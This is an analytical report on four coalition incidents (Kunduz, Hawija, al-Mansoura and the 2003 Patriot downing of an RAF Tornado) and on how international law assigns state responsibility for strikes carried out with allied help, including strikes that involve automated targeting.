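At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait fired at what its computer had labelled an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado coming in to land at Ali Al Salem. Its pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and its navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly. (British records such as the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) date the incident to 22 March, because it was still that day in London.)

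The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the RAF's inquiry, explains why the computer labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile. The computer compared the track's flight profile with stored criteria. These were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles on sale around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

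The battery also queried the aircraft electronically. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers such queries with a code, and the coalition in Iraq used both encrypted and unencrypted codes. The battery could query for the encrypted code but had not loaded the unencrypted ones. The Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a type of power failure that the cockpit did not display. If so, the aircraft might not have answered an unencrypted query either, but the board still thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

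The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the aircraft's label as its path changed.

People therefore decided to fire, and the engagement would have satisfied a rule that a person must approve each attack. The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, but "autonomous" there refers to a unit working apart from its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew contacted their battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them that a friendly aircraft was returning.

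Command over the airspace was also divided between the American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which had tactical control of all air defence, and the land commander in Kuwait, who held operational command of the Army's batteries. The Tornado followed the published height and speed for its return, but the published procedures did not account for where the batteries were. Another procedure covered aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the crew could have used it only if they had known about the failure.

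Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules, and that the incident had no single cause. The Register (2004) reported a harsher description of the Americans as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The inquiry's account is more useful to designers of such systems because it found that the crew were fully trained, but in responding to generic threats and not in recognising false alarms.

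The published summary blames no individual and covers only the British inquiry, which shared evidence with a parallel US Army inquiry. The RAF recommended improving the Tornado's cockpit warning and requiring a check of the identification equipment after take-off, both of which Britain could do itself. But Britain could not change the Patriot's criteria, so the board could only recommend sending the Americans its full report and having British liaison officers follow up on what they did. Patriots were a danger to American aircraft too. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, they shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

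Allies accept automatic missile defence largely because a missile has nobody on board, and the Patriot's computer was wrong about exactly that.

### Kunduz, 2009

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German-led base, and the insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to draw off some of the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) sets out what happened next almost minute by minute.

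The base commander was Colonel Georg Klein, whom the judgment calls Colonel K. He served in ISAF under a German general. An informant told the base about the hijacking at around 8 p.m., and a surveillance aircraft found the tankers at about 12:15 a.m. Its video showed them with several vehicles and numerous people. Klein relied on the informant, who reported through an interpreter, to find out who those people were. A captain went back and forth between the interpreter and the command post and had at least seven calls put through. The informant kept saying that only insurgents were there.

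The surveillance aircraft left at 12.48 a.m. because it was short of fuel. When Klein's staff asked for another, ISAF headquarters replied that they could have one only if troops were in contact with the enemy. At about 1 a.m. Klein declared "troops in contact", although none were, and two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later. The only evidence that the situation met ISAF's condition for sending aircraft was the word of the officer who wanted them.

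The American crews questioned the strike to some extent. They suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but Klein refused. According to German prosecutors, however, they also recommended heavier bombs than the 500-pound ones he chose. Abdul Hanan, an Afghan who lost two sons, later alleged that the pilots had demanded more reconnaissance, but a German appeal court held that he had offered no suitable evidence for this. The pilots could not tell insurgents from villagers by their clothes. They dropped two bombs at 1.49 a.m., 39 minutes after they arrived.

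The informant's description matched the video on the tankers and the scene around them, which the prosecutors counted in Klein's favour. But the camera could not distinguish fighters from civilians, so Klein had only the informant's word for the most important claim, that no civilians were there.

Nobody has established how many people died. Federal prosecutors thought it probable that the bombs had killed or injured about 50 people, significantly more of them Taliban than civilians. Germany nevertheless paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people, without admitting liability. Hanan's lawyer was authorized to act for the relatives of another 113 people allegedly killed. Meloni (2021), who advised Hanan in the case, writes in *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* of around a hundred civilians killed and injured. These differences will probably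 remain, because German investigators reached the sandbank almost eleven hours after the bombing and found no bodies, and the prosecutors said local customs ruled out exhumations and DNA tests.

Hanan's sons, Abdul Bayan and Nesarullah, were twelve and eight.

The federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation of Klein and a staff sergeant on 12 March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. Klein could be guilty of the relevant war crime only if he had been certain of excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed him when he said he had expected none. The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the military gain.

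The prosecutor's decision matters to coalitions mainly because he treated any breach of ISAF's rules of engagement as irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. The rules protected civilians more than the law required, and he regarded them as a restriction the coalition had imposed on itself for political reasons. A court could find a limit on autonomy that a government adopts as policy just as irrelevant.

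The Düsseldorf Court of Appeal rejected Hanan's attempt to force a prosecution in February 2011, largely because his submission did not discuss enough of the evidence, some of which was classified. The Federal Constitutional Court refused his complaint in May 2015. It held that more eyewitnesses would not have changed the outcome, since the case depended on what Klein had known. Relatives also sued Germany for damages, and the Federal Court of Justice dismissed their claims in 2016.

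Hanan then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the investigation had been inadequate. Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and Britain all submitted comments. On 16 February 2021 the Grand Chamber decided unanimously that Germany had not violated the European Convention on Human Rights (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The court did not rule on whether the strike itself was lawful, but it held that Germany had been obliged to investigate, partly because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes in Afghanistan. ECCHR, the Berlin legal organisation that supported Hanan, was disappointed by the result but welcomed the finding that Germany had a duty to investigate (*European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility*, 2021).

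The state whose officer had given the order therefore had the duty to investigate, even though the aircraft belonged to another state. Hanan could not have brought the same case against the United States, which is not a party to the convention.

Franz Josef Jung, who had been Germany's defence minister at the time of the strike, resigned from the cabinet in November 2009 over the handling of information about it, and the country's most senior soldier lost his post. Klein, by contrast, was later promoted to brigadier general. According to ECCHR, the promotion added to the disappointment in northern Afghanistan, where many of the bereaved were still asking for an official apology.

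### Hawija, 2015

Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a group of warehouses in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State was making car bombs. Americans had found, classified and approved the target before anyone formally asked the Dutch to attack it. A Dutch commission of inquiry (Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija, 2025) spent years reconstructing how that happened.

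American analysts had been preparing the target since December 2014. They had four intelligence reports, and another agency pointed out that the warehouses had drive-through access, which suited the production of car bombs. Of 13 image scans between December and April, only three showed activity. Observers detected home-made explosives at the site about six times, but nobody estimated how much was there. The CIA agreed to the target on the basis of four human sources. According to the US Army's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, the CIA also warned of possible damage because of the "adjacent residential neighborhood".

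The coalition's limit for expected civilian deaths was zero. The first plan, for five bombs of the 500-pound class, carried too high a risk, so planners replaced them with one heavy bomb and five smaller ones. This lowered the estimate to no deaths at night and one by day, the site's guard. The target was a bomb factory, and secondary explosions turned out to be the main danger, but the estimate covered only the effects of the coalition's own bombs. Under the doctrine, the commander only had to be "cognizant" of secondary explosions.

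Lieutenant General Terry, the American commander of the task force, approved the target on 29 May and wanted it attacked as soon as possible. Iraqi officers also agreed to it. On 31 May the coalition asked the Netherlands to carry out the attack, because only the Dutch and the Americans had the smaller bombs and the Americans were probably using theirs in Syria.

The Dutch red card holder at the air operations centre in Qatar and a colleague objected to the planned attack time of 9 p.m. because people would be outdoors to cool off. One of them also remembered that worshippers would walk home from a mosque through the industrial area. The American planner resisted, since a later attack meant rearranging a refuelling aircraft, but then moved the attack to 11:58 p.m. The commission thought the two officers had acted carefully. Their objection may well have saved lives, and it shows that a national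 veto can change an ally's plan.

The Dutch could not test the intelligence in the same way. Most of it belonged to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. One red card holder recalled that the Americans sometimes let him read a document in a corner, and that he could tell something from their faces. The senior Dutch representative at US Central Command described a working agreement not to question each other's material: "Intel was intel and we trusted each other." The detachment commander in Jordan, who formally held the red card, told the commission that if the Americans found a target good enough, the Netherlands would carry out the attack.

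The Dutch had no legal adviser in Qatar until the end of June 2015 and no expert from their military intelligence service there until mid-2016. Denmark sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer at the start. A Danish officer told the commission that when the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their intelligence officer had found the information too weak.

The Dutch position was not unusual for a junior partner. *Civilian Protection in Partnered Conflicts* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and colleagues, 2018) cites research finding that the United States often asked allies in Afghanistan to take on missions without being able to tell them why. In this case, though, The Hague had a clear warning. In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes a memo of 31 October 2014 in which the head of Dutch military intelligence told the chief of defence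 that Dutch staff could not see the data behind American targets. That same month, a Dutch serviceman in Qatar wrote that he had to assume the damage estimates were right because he was not allowed to look at them.

A better position would have required dozens of extra posts, which would have taken up to a year to fill. The Netherlands did not send the extra people because its cabinet had already fixed the size of the mission in a letter to parliament. This cap on troop numbers left the country less able to apply its own limits on force.

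The pilots released their bombs from 8 to 16 kilometres away, too far to see people on the ground. The heavy bomb did not explode. The first small bomb set off a blast larger than anything the pilots had seen. An American summary from that September, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), reports 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. It concludes that civilians probably died and that the attack was lawful.

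According to the commission, at least 70 civilians died. Governments argued about that figure for months. In November 2019 the Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told parliament that about 70 people had died, including both Islamic State fighters and civilians, and later insisted that the Americans had never confirmed the number of civilians. The US defence secretary replied that the coalition's published total had included 70 civilian deaths since April 2017, although an administrative error had kept Hawija off the list. The American standard for counting deaths was that they were "more likely than not" to have occurred. In a 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, a member gave the toll as 85.

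The two governments also explained the explosion differently. Officials at US Central Command told the commission that there had been no sign of so much explosive, and that Hawija was an outlier among many attacks on bomb factories. Bijleveld had told parliament in 2020 that experts assessed the risk of secondary explosions before the strike. The commission found no trace of such an assessment, and the red card holders, who suspected that she meant them, said they had not made one. The American account is more credible, but it does not explain why the commander accepted so little information about a site next to homes. The commission concluded that he knowingly took a risk, and that the Netherlands did too in how it staffed its desk in Qatar.

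The Dutch public did not learn until 2019 that Dutch aircraft had carried out the strike. In their report that night, the pilots answered "no" to the question about civilian casualties for all six bombs, while their commander was telephoning The Hague to say that they were likely. He left this suspicion out of the report that went to prosecutors, who heard of it eight months later. When prosecutors examined the strike in 2017, they worked from material supplied by the defence ministry, including the American investigations, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Antwoorden op feitelijke vragen over de Reactie Commissie Sorgdrager F-16 videobeelden Hawija* (2025).

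The ministry had told the commission that a video of the damage, filmed the following morning, had been overwritten. The video turned up at an air base in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report. In the addendum, the commission says the footage made it extremely unlikely that no civilians had died, and accuses the minister at the time and senior officials of hiding behind the American investigations.

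Nobody appears to have faced charges. A motion of no confidence in the government failed in 2019, relatives have sued the Dutch state, and the ministry has kept the outcome of an internal inquiry into the detachment commander confidential. "If you make a mistake, you have to come back and apologize," the mayor of Hawija said, according to the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

A state can also depend on its allies to learn the effects of its own strikes. After a separate inquiry into a 2016 Dutch strike on Mosul, *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) recommended that coalition partners agree to tell the Netherlands immediately about any report of civilian casualties from Dutch attacks.

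### Al-Mansoura, 2017

On the night of 20 March 2017, coalition aircraft bombed a school building that housed displaced families in al-Mansoura, near Raqqa in Syria. German Tornados had photographed the site shortly before the attack. Germany's parliament had authorised reconnaissance and refuelling flights against Islamic State, but not air strikes.

Much less is public about this incident than about the other three. Germany's role became known through press reports of a closed briefing to parliament's defence committee, and the government declined to discuss the details publicly. There seems to be no published German inquiry or court judgment. It is therefore unclear who first proposed the building as a target, how German analysts interpreted the pictures, or how much weight the coalition gave them.

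The coalition at first said it had hit Islamic State fighters. Human Rights Watch visited the town and counted at least 40 dead, including children. The UN's commission of inquiry on Syria put the death toll at about 150 and found no support for the claim that fighters had been using the school.

Germany kept to its mandate, since no German aircraft dropped a bomb. Its control ended when it handed over the pictures, and a photograph of a roof would not have shown who was sleeping underneath. Lewis and colleagues list several conditions that governments may set before they release intelligence: a promise to protect civilians beyond what the law requires, regular legal training, and the right to scrutinise operations that use the material. Only the right of scrutiny would let the contributing state find out how a particular picture was used, usually after the attack.

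### Comparing the four

| | Tornado, 2003 | Kunduz, 2009 | Hawija, 2015 | Al-Mansoura, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected by** | US Patriot radar | Informant, then surveillance aircraft | US intelligence | Not public; German aircraft took photographs |
| **Classified by** | Patriot computer | German colonel, relying on the informant | US analysts | Not public |
| **Approved by** | US battery crew | German colonel | US commander and Iraqi officers; Dutch officers accepted the task | US-led coalition |
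| **Fired by** | United States | United States | Netherlands | Coalition aircraft |
| **What those deciding knew** | A missile symbol and no reply to the query | Video of a crowd; one informant's word that it was all insurgents | A bomb factory near homes, with an unknown amount of explosive | Not public |
| **Rules that applied** | US self-defence rules | ISAF's rules; German criminal law | Coalition limit of zero expected civilian deaths; Dutch rules of engagement | German ban on taking part in strikes; coalition rules for the attack |
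| **Deaths** | 2 | Disputed: about 50 killed or injured, or more than 90 killed | At least 70 civilians; 85 according to one MP | Disputed: at least 40, or about 150 |
| **Held to account** | Nobody named in the British summary | No prosecution; a minister resigned | No known charges; civil claim against the state | Nobody publicly |
| **What it shows about control** | A person can approve an attack with little to go on except a machine's label | An ally's safeguard can depend on the word of the officer it is meant to restrain | A veto is only as good as what its holder may see | A state can keep to its own limit and still contribute to a strike |

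People are known to have approved the attack in three of the four incidents; the details of the fourth, al-Mansoura, are not public. More time did not reliably make their approval better informed. The Patriot crew had a minute, the F-15s were over the sandbank for 39 minutes, and the Dutch had two days to examine a target that the Americans had been studying for months. The extra time at Hawija helped the Dutch officers assess the hour of the attack, which was the one thing they could assess themselves. A rule guaranteeing an officer five minutes per target would not have helped them assess the explosives there.

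The three incidents without an automated engagement are good evidence about how allies pass information to each other. If software had labelled the warehouses in Hawija a bomb factory, the Dutch would have found the label just as hard to check, and perhaps harder, because they could at least observe the Americans in person. At Kunduz, an automated system for assigning aircraft would have acted on the false entry about troops in contact as readily as the headquarters did, unless it could compare the entry with the troops' actual positions.

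No machine chose a target in any of the four incidents, so they cannot show whether autonomous weapons would kill more civilians or fewer. They are also among the worst cases. The Dutch defence ministry said in 2019 that its aircraft had used weapons about 2,100 times in the campaign against Islamic State, and that it knew of civilian casualties on three missions. The true number of such missions may be higher, given how long the casualties at Hawija stayed hidden, but the great majority of the attacks relied on the same trust in allied intelligence and led to no inquiry.

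In two of the cases, people proposed changes rather than only approving or refusing. The American pilots at Kunduz offered to frighten the crowd away, and the Dutch officers bargained over the timing. With a weapon that selects its own targets, the designers would have to think of such alternatives in advance. This is a reason to keep people involved near the end of the targeting chain, but a weak one, because the pilots still dropped the bombs after the colonel rejected their suggestion.

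Of the four incidents, only the Patriot case provides direct evidence about machines, and the Patriot was an older kind of system. People had written its criteria for recognising missiles, so the RAF board could identify the ones that were too broad and say how to tighten them. Software that has learned to recognise missiles from thousands of examples may contain no such criteria for an ally's investigators to find, even if its owner gives them access.

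## When a state is legally responsible for an ally's strike

The inquiries into Kunduz and Hawija mostly examined what particular officers knew and did. A state's responsibility under international law is a separate matter, so a state may owe compensation for a strike even if prosecutors clear every officer who took part. It is also possible for a state's own inquiry to condemn a strike for which the state owes nothing.

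The main rules are in a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not set those obligations, which for a strike come mainly from the law of war. Each state is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations, so being allied with the state that fires does not by itself make a country responsible for the strike.

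### Whose act the strike is

In the earlier example, an officer from State B approved an area and launched the drone that destroyed the truck. Soldiers of any rank are organs of their state under Article 4, so the strike was B's act. It would still be B's act if the officer had broken B's own limit on autonomy by approving a larger area or a longer flight, because Article 7 attributes officials' acts to their state even when they exceed their authority. The classic precedent is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers.

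In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin proposes a separate framework for attributing conduct that involves AI and observes that lawyers have neglected state responsibility in this field. For an armed drone, though, attribution seems fairly easy, because somebody in B's forces switched it on. Showing that B broke a rule is much harder when the machine made a mistake that nobody foresaw.

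If the engineers who wrote the software work for a private company, their conduct is attributable to a state if that state's law has given the company governmental powers, or if they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. An ordinary sale of software probably meets neither condition. If a commercial program mislabels a bus, the state that used the label is a more likely defendant than the state where the company is based.

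When one state lends an organ to another, Article 6 can shift responsibility for its conduct to the borrower. In 1931, an arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for the negligence of a British consul in Persia who lost papers while temporarily running the French consulate. Responsibility shifts only if the borrower has exclusive direction and control, so ordinary cooperation is not enough. Swiss officers who policed Liechtenstein's border remained Switzerland's responsibility because Swiss law governed them.

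Few coalition contingents would meet this test. If a general from State A has operational control over State B's drone squadron, the squadron does not become an organ of A, because B keeps full command. A government with a red card, which lets it refuse a mission, has not handed over exclusive control either, so it remains responsible for its forces on the missions it allows. The British aircrew embedded with allied forces over Syria in 2015 are more likely to meet the test, though a claimant could argue that Britain was still responsible for them because British law continued to apply to them.

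### NATO and the Nuhanović judgment

In 2011 the commission adopted separate articles on international organisations. Under these articles, if a state lends troops to an organisation, their conduct is attributable to the organisation when it has effective control over that conduct. NATO could therefore be responsible for a strike that its headquarters planned and directed. It would also be responsible for the conduct of its own staff, for example if they set a reckless threshold in its targeting program.

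Governments have sometimes argued that an international organisation is responsible instead of them. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights accepted this argument for the NATO-led force in Kosovo. It attributed the force's detention of a man to the United Nations because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control". The court therefore refused to hear his claims against France and Norway. He could not bring the case against the UN either, because it is not a party to the human rights convention.

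The Dutch Supreme Court took a different approach in September 2013. Hasan Nuhanović had been a UN interpreter in Srebrenica, where a Dutch battalion served under UN command. After Bosnian Serb forces took the town in July 1995, his family sheltered at the battalion's base. The battalion made his younger brother leave, and his father, who could have stayed, went too. Serb forces killed them both. The Dutch government argued that the battalion's conduct was attributable only to the UN. The court held that the same conduct can be attributable to both an organisation and a state, and that the Netherlands had effective control over what its troops did at the time. It did not have to decide whether the UN also had effective control.

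After *Nuhanović*, a government in a Dutch court cannot escape responsibility merely by showing that an international organisation was in command. But the Dutch government had been closely involved in the evacuation from Srebrenica. The case for dual attribution would be weaker if a contingent carried out a NATO order without consulting its government. The judgment would also be of little use against State C, whose radar crew had no control over B's drone.

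### The case against State C

C operated a radar and shared what it detected, which is normally lawful. To hold C responsible for B's strike, a claimant would usually rely on Article 16, the rule on aid or assistance. Suppose the supposed military truck was carrying farm workers. The argument has four premises:

1. C's help contributed significantly to the strike.
2. C knew the circumstances that made the strike wrongful.
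3. The strike was an internationally wrongful act by B.
4. The strike would also have been wrongful if C had carried it out.

If all four are true, C is responsible for its assistance, while B remains responsible for the strike.

The first premise requires C's help to have been significant, but not essential. If C's radar found the truck and the drone had no other data, the contribution was clearly significant. The premise is harder to establish if two other allied radars were following the same truck. C would not have to compensate anyone for a strike that would clearly have happened without its help. In a network with several sensors on every target, each contributing state could make this argument, which would leave only B to pay compensation.

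Most complaints about human control fail at the third premise. B's drone engaged people, which C's rule says machines may never do, but that rule is C's national policy and B never accepted it. An act is internationally wrongful only if it breaches an international obligation of the state that committed it. If the only objection to the strike is that no human made the decision, B has breached no international obligation and C has not assisted a wrongful act. German prosecutors reasoned in a similar way about ISAF's rules of engagement after the Kunduz airstrike.

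C could try to make its policy an obligation for B through a binding agreement that B will not use C's radar data to attack people without a person's approval. If B broke the agreement, it would commit a wrongful act against C. The breach would give C a claim against B and would not make C an accomplice, because C would be the injured party. The farm workers' families would have no claim under the agreement. However, governments often put military arrangements into memoranda that they do not intend to be legally binding.

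The third premise is harder to dismiss for a government that regards human control as existing law. Germany, for example, says the law already requires humans to make the decision over life and death. If Germany is right, and if this means a separate decision about each target, every attack on people without such a decision is wrongful. A German official who supplied data for such an attack would be helping an ally do something Germany considers illegal. A government that calls the same standard a policy avoids this difficulty. Whether a state calls the standard law or policy can therefore affect what it may safely share, even if its own weapons follow the same procedure either way.

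B may also have broken a rule of the law of war that every ally accepts. It may have attacked without doing what was feasible to check that the truck was military, or used a weapon that could not distinguish trucks from buses in that valley. Civilian deaths alone do not prove a breach. Many lawyers hold that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not breach the law, and if B took every feasible precaution, the third premise may fail again. The farm workers' families would then face a responsibility gap, because B would have committed no wrongful act and C therefore could not have wrongfully assisted one.

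Governments accused of complicity often argue that the strike itself was lawful. In April 1986, American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya, and Libya said that Britain was partly responsible. Britain could hardly deny that it had provided the bases or known what they were for, but it argued that the raid was lawful self-defence. The UN General Assembly condemned the attack as a violation of international law, but the dispute never reached a court that could settle it.

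The fourth premise causes little difficulty when B has broken a rule that binds everyone, such as the ban on attacking civilians, but it matters more when B has breached a treaty that C never joined.

### Knowledge or intent

If B's strike broke the law of war and C's help was significant, the argument depends on the second premise, whose requirements can be read in two ways.

The text of Article 16 requires only "knowledge of the circumstances" of the wrongful act. On this reading, C is responsible if it knew the facts that made the strike unlawful and helped anyway, whatever its reasons. During the drafting, one member of the International Law Commission argued that intent was very difficult to establish, particularly for minor offences. He thought intent should make a state's position worse but should not be required for responsibility.

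The commission's official commentary is stricter. It requires the assisting state to give its help "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, and actually to have intended this, because states help each other constantly and a state that provides money or equipment should not bear the risk that the recipient will misuse it. A government that shares thousands of radar tracks a day would benefit from this reading.

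Requiring intent is a problem because hardly any government wants its ally to kill civilians unlawfully, though it may tolerate unlawful strikes in order to defeat the enemy. If "intent" meant desire, Article 16 would almost never apply to coalition warfare. Some lawyers therefore treat a state as intending a result when it is practically certain that its help will produce that result.

*Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016) lists several controversies to which these rules apply, including the use of allies' airspace for the invasion of Iraq and help with American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan. The international lawyers Nolte and Aust concluded that the rules on complicity were not developed enough to give clear answers in all such cases. The table shows where the readings differ, assuming the other three premises hold.

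| What C knows or wants | Responsible if knowledge is enough? | Responsible if intent is required? |
|---|---|---|
| C has no reason to expect an unlawful strike | No | No |
| C knows that some of B's earlier strikes were unlawful, but not whether this one will be | Disputed | Probably not |
| C is practically certain that the strike will be unlawful, but would prefer a lawful one | Yes | Disputed |
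| C wants to help with an unlawful strike | Yes | Yes |

C's radar crew saw a moving object, so C probably falls in the first row. State A, which supplied the software, may be in a worse position. In the invented valley, about two thirds of the vehicles flagged at the lower threshold were civilian. Suppose A knows this and knows that B's drone attacks whatever the software flags. Wanting only the military vehicles destroyed would not help A if knowledge is enough to make it responsible. It might not help under the stricter reading either, because civilian deaths would be practically certain. A's best defence might be that only the company's engineers had seen the error rate.

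A live feed also changes when a state acquires its knowledge. C may learn which strikes its data contributed to only when reports of civilian deaths arrive, but it then has that knowledge when it decides to leave the feed running. After enough similar reports, it would be difficult for C to claim that it knew nothing about the next strike.

This gives contributing states a reason not to ask questions. If C had a right to examine how an ally used the data, it might discover unlawful strikes and then have to stop sharing or risk becoming complicit. Many lawyers would treat a deliberate refusal to look as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is hard to prove. If CNN's report about the Caribbean boats is right, Britain did what Article 16 is meant to encourage when it stopped sharing their positions.

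### Several responsible states, and few courts

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may pursue any of them. Suppose states A and B jointly planned and carried out an unlawful strike that caused 10 million euros in damage. The injured state could claim against either, but it could not collect more than 10 million in total. A state that paid might then ask the other to contribute.

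Nauru used this approach for damage from phosphate mining. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had administered the island together, but Nauru sued only Australia at the International Court of Justice. The court rejected Australia's objection that Nauru could not sue it without the others. Australia later agreed to pay a sum corresponding to the full claim, and the other two governments agreed to contribute.

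If different states supply the radar feed, the classifier and the drone for a strike, their contributions may not amount to one joint act. If each state commits its own breach, its responsibility depends on its own conduct, even if the breaches cause the same damage. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania was responsible for damage to British warships because it had failed to warn them of mines that another state had apparently laid. A claimant who can show that C breached a duty of its own, such as a duty to pass on a warning, does not need the complicity argument.

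That could be a considerable advantage in court. The International Court of Justice will not decide a case if it must first rule on the conduct of a state that has not consented to the proceedings. A claim that C assisted B requires a finding that B acted unlawfully, so B can usually block the case by withholding consent. Nauru's case against Australia could proceed because Australia had obligations of its own as one of the three administrators.

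Often no state wants to sue. Iraq, for example, was fighting alongside the coalition that attacked Hawija, and Iraqi officers had agreed to the attack. Relatives of the dead generally have to sue in a national court, under a rule that protects them.

### The duty to ensure respect

Common Article 1, the opening article of all four Geneva Conventions, obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect for" the conventions in all circumstances. Most lawyers agree that this at least forbids states from encouraging or assisting violations by others. The Red Cross holds that a state may not knowingly contribute to a violation, whatever its intentions. If that is right, a claimant can avoid the dispute over whether Article 16 requires intent whenever the firing state has broken the conventions.

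States disagree much more about whether they must take positive steps to prevent an ally's violations. *Partnered Operations and the Positive Duties of Co-Parties* (Wentker, 2022) sets out the positions. The Red Cross says they must. The State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that the United States did not share this "expansive interpretation", and the Pentagon repeated the objection in 2019. Australia has also criticized the interpretation. The Canadian government argued in court that Common Article 1 did not apply at all to states with no involvement in the conflict, and the Federal Court agreed. Some scholars reject any duty concerning other states' conduct.

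The same American legal adviser said that the United States would consider the law of state responsibility, and its partners' compliance with the law of war, when assessing whether its assistance was lawful. So the United States accepted that an ally's violations could make American help unlawful, but not that it had a general duty to prevent them.

Wentker tries to avoid the general dispute by considering only states that are parties to a conflict on the same side. He argues that they have positive duties regarding each other's conduct, which come partly from rules they already accept, such as the duty to take precautions in military operations. On this view, if C is fighting alongside B and learns that the truck is carrying civilians, C would have to do what it could, probably by warning B.

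This seems a sensible account of how a coalition should behave, and it is easier to defend than a duty on every state. But its usefulness depends on who counts as a party to the conflict, and governments often avoid saying whether they are one. The United States refuelled Saudi aircraft over Yemen, supplied targeting intelligence and placed officers in a coalition command centre, yet a Pentagon spokesperson said it was not a party to the civil war. A state that contributes only radar data could easily take the same position.

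### What the Ramstein judgment requires

Relatives of a drone strike's victims have tested a host state's duties in Germany, where the United States has an air base at Ramstein, in Rhineland-Palatinate. Frau and Brunner (2026) recount in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* that the US Air Force told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it would build a satellite relay station at the base and would also use it to control armed drones abroad. Germany did not object. According to ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences*, the United States could not control its drones over Yemen in real time without the data that passes through Ramstein.

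In August 2012 an American drone strike killed members of the bin Ali Jaber family in Yemen. Relatives sued in the United States, but the court there treated the strike's legality as a political question and did not examine it, according to the Münster court's statement in ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. In 2014 the relatives also sued Germany to stop the use of Ramstein for such strikes.

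A court in Cologne dismissed the case, but in March 2019 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster partly reversed that decision. It found important indications that past American strikes involving Ramstein had been unlawful, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). It ordered the government to make sure that American use of the base for strikes in Yemen complied with international law, and to press Washington to comply if necessary. The Federal Administrative Court overturned this order in November 2020 because it considered Germany's diplomatic efforts sufficient.

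Two of the relatives went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled against them on 15 July 2025. But it also held that Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even when events take place abroad. This can become a specific duty to protect people's lives from another state, and those people need not be German or live in Germany. The judgment sets two conditions:

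- There is a sufficient link to German public authority. The courts must look at all the circumstances, and Germany must have made a specific contribution of some weight.
- There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life. Weighty evidence must give real cause to fear such violations, rather than show only that they are possible.

Judges assessing that danger must give considerable weight to the legal view of the government bodies responsible for foreign and security policy, as long as that view is defensible. The relatives failed on the second condition because the court found no serious danger of systematic violations.

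If both conditions are met, Germany must work towards the ally's compliance with the law. It has considerable freedom in how it does this, and may use diplomatic talks. It need not automatically close the base or cut the connection, but it can take stronger measures than talks. During the war on Iran in March 2026, the German newspaper taz wrote that the government could ban American flights over Germany if it wanted to hinder the attacks.

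The Ramstein duty covers some situations that Article 16 does not. A claimant need not prove that Germany knowingly helped with a particular unlawful strike, and the duty applies before the next strike. But the duty requires systematic violations, so one unlawful strike, or several unrelated ones, would not be enough. The judgment interprets the German constitution, so it does not bind Spain, Britain or any other state that hosts allied forces.

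Critics mainly object to the weight that judges must give the government's view. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) welcomes the court's first recognition that such a duty can exist when all the harm occurs abroad, but argues that the court missed a chance to make the duty enforceable. The objection is strong because a government that helps an ally has an interest in finding the ally's legal position defensible.

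In a later case, a Palestinian from Gaza challenged German licences for exporting tank parts to Israel after Israeli attacks killed his wife and infant daughter. The Constitutional Court dismissed his complaint as inadmissible in February 2026. The court considered the existing export rules enough to fulfil Germany's general mandate, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), by lawyers at ECCHR, which had backed his complaint and the Yemeni one. The court did not apply the two Ramstein conditions. So far, the duty has not led the court to order any change in German policy.

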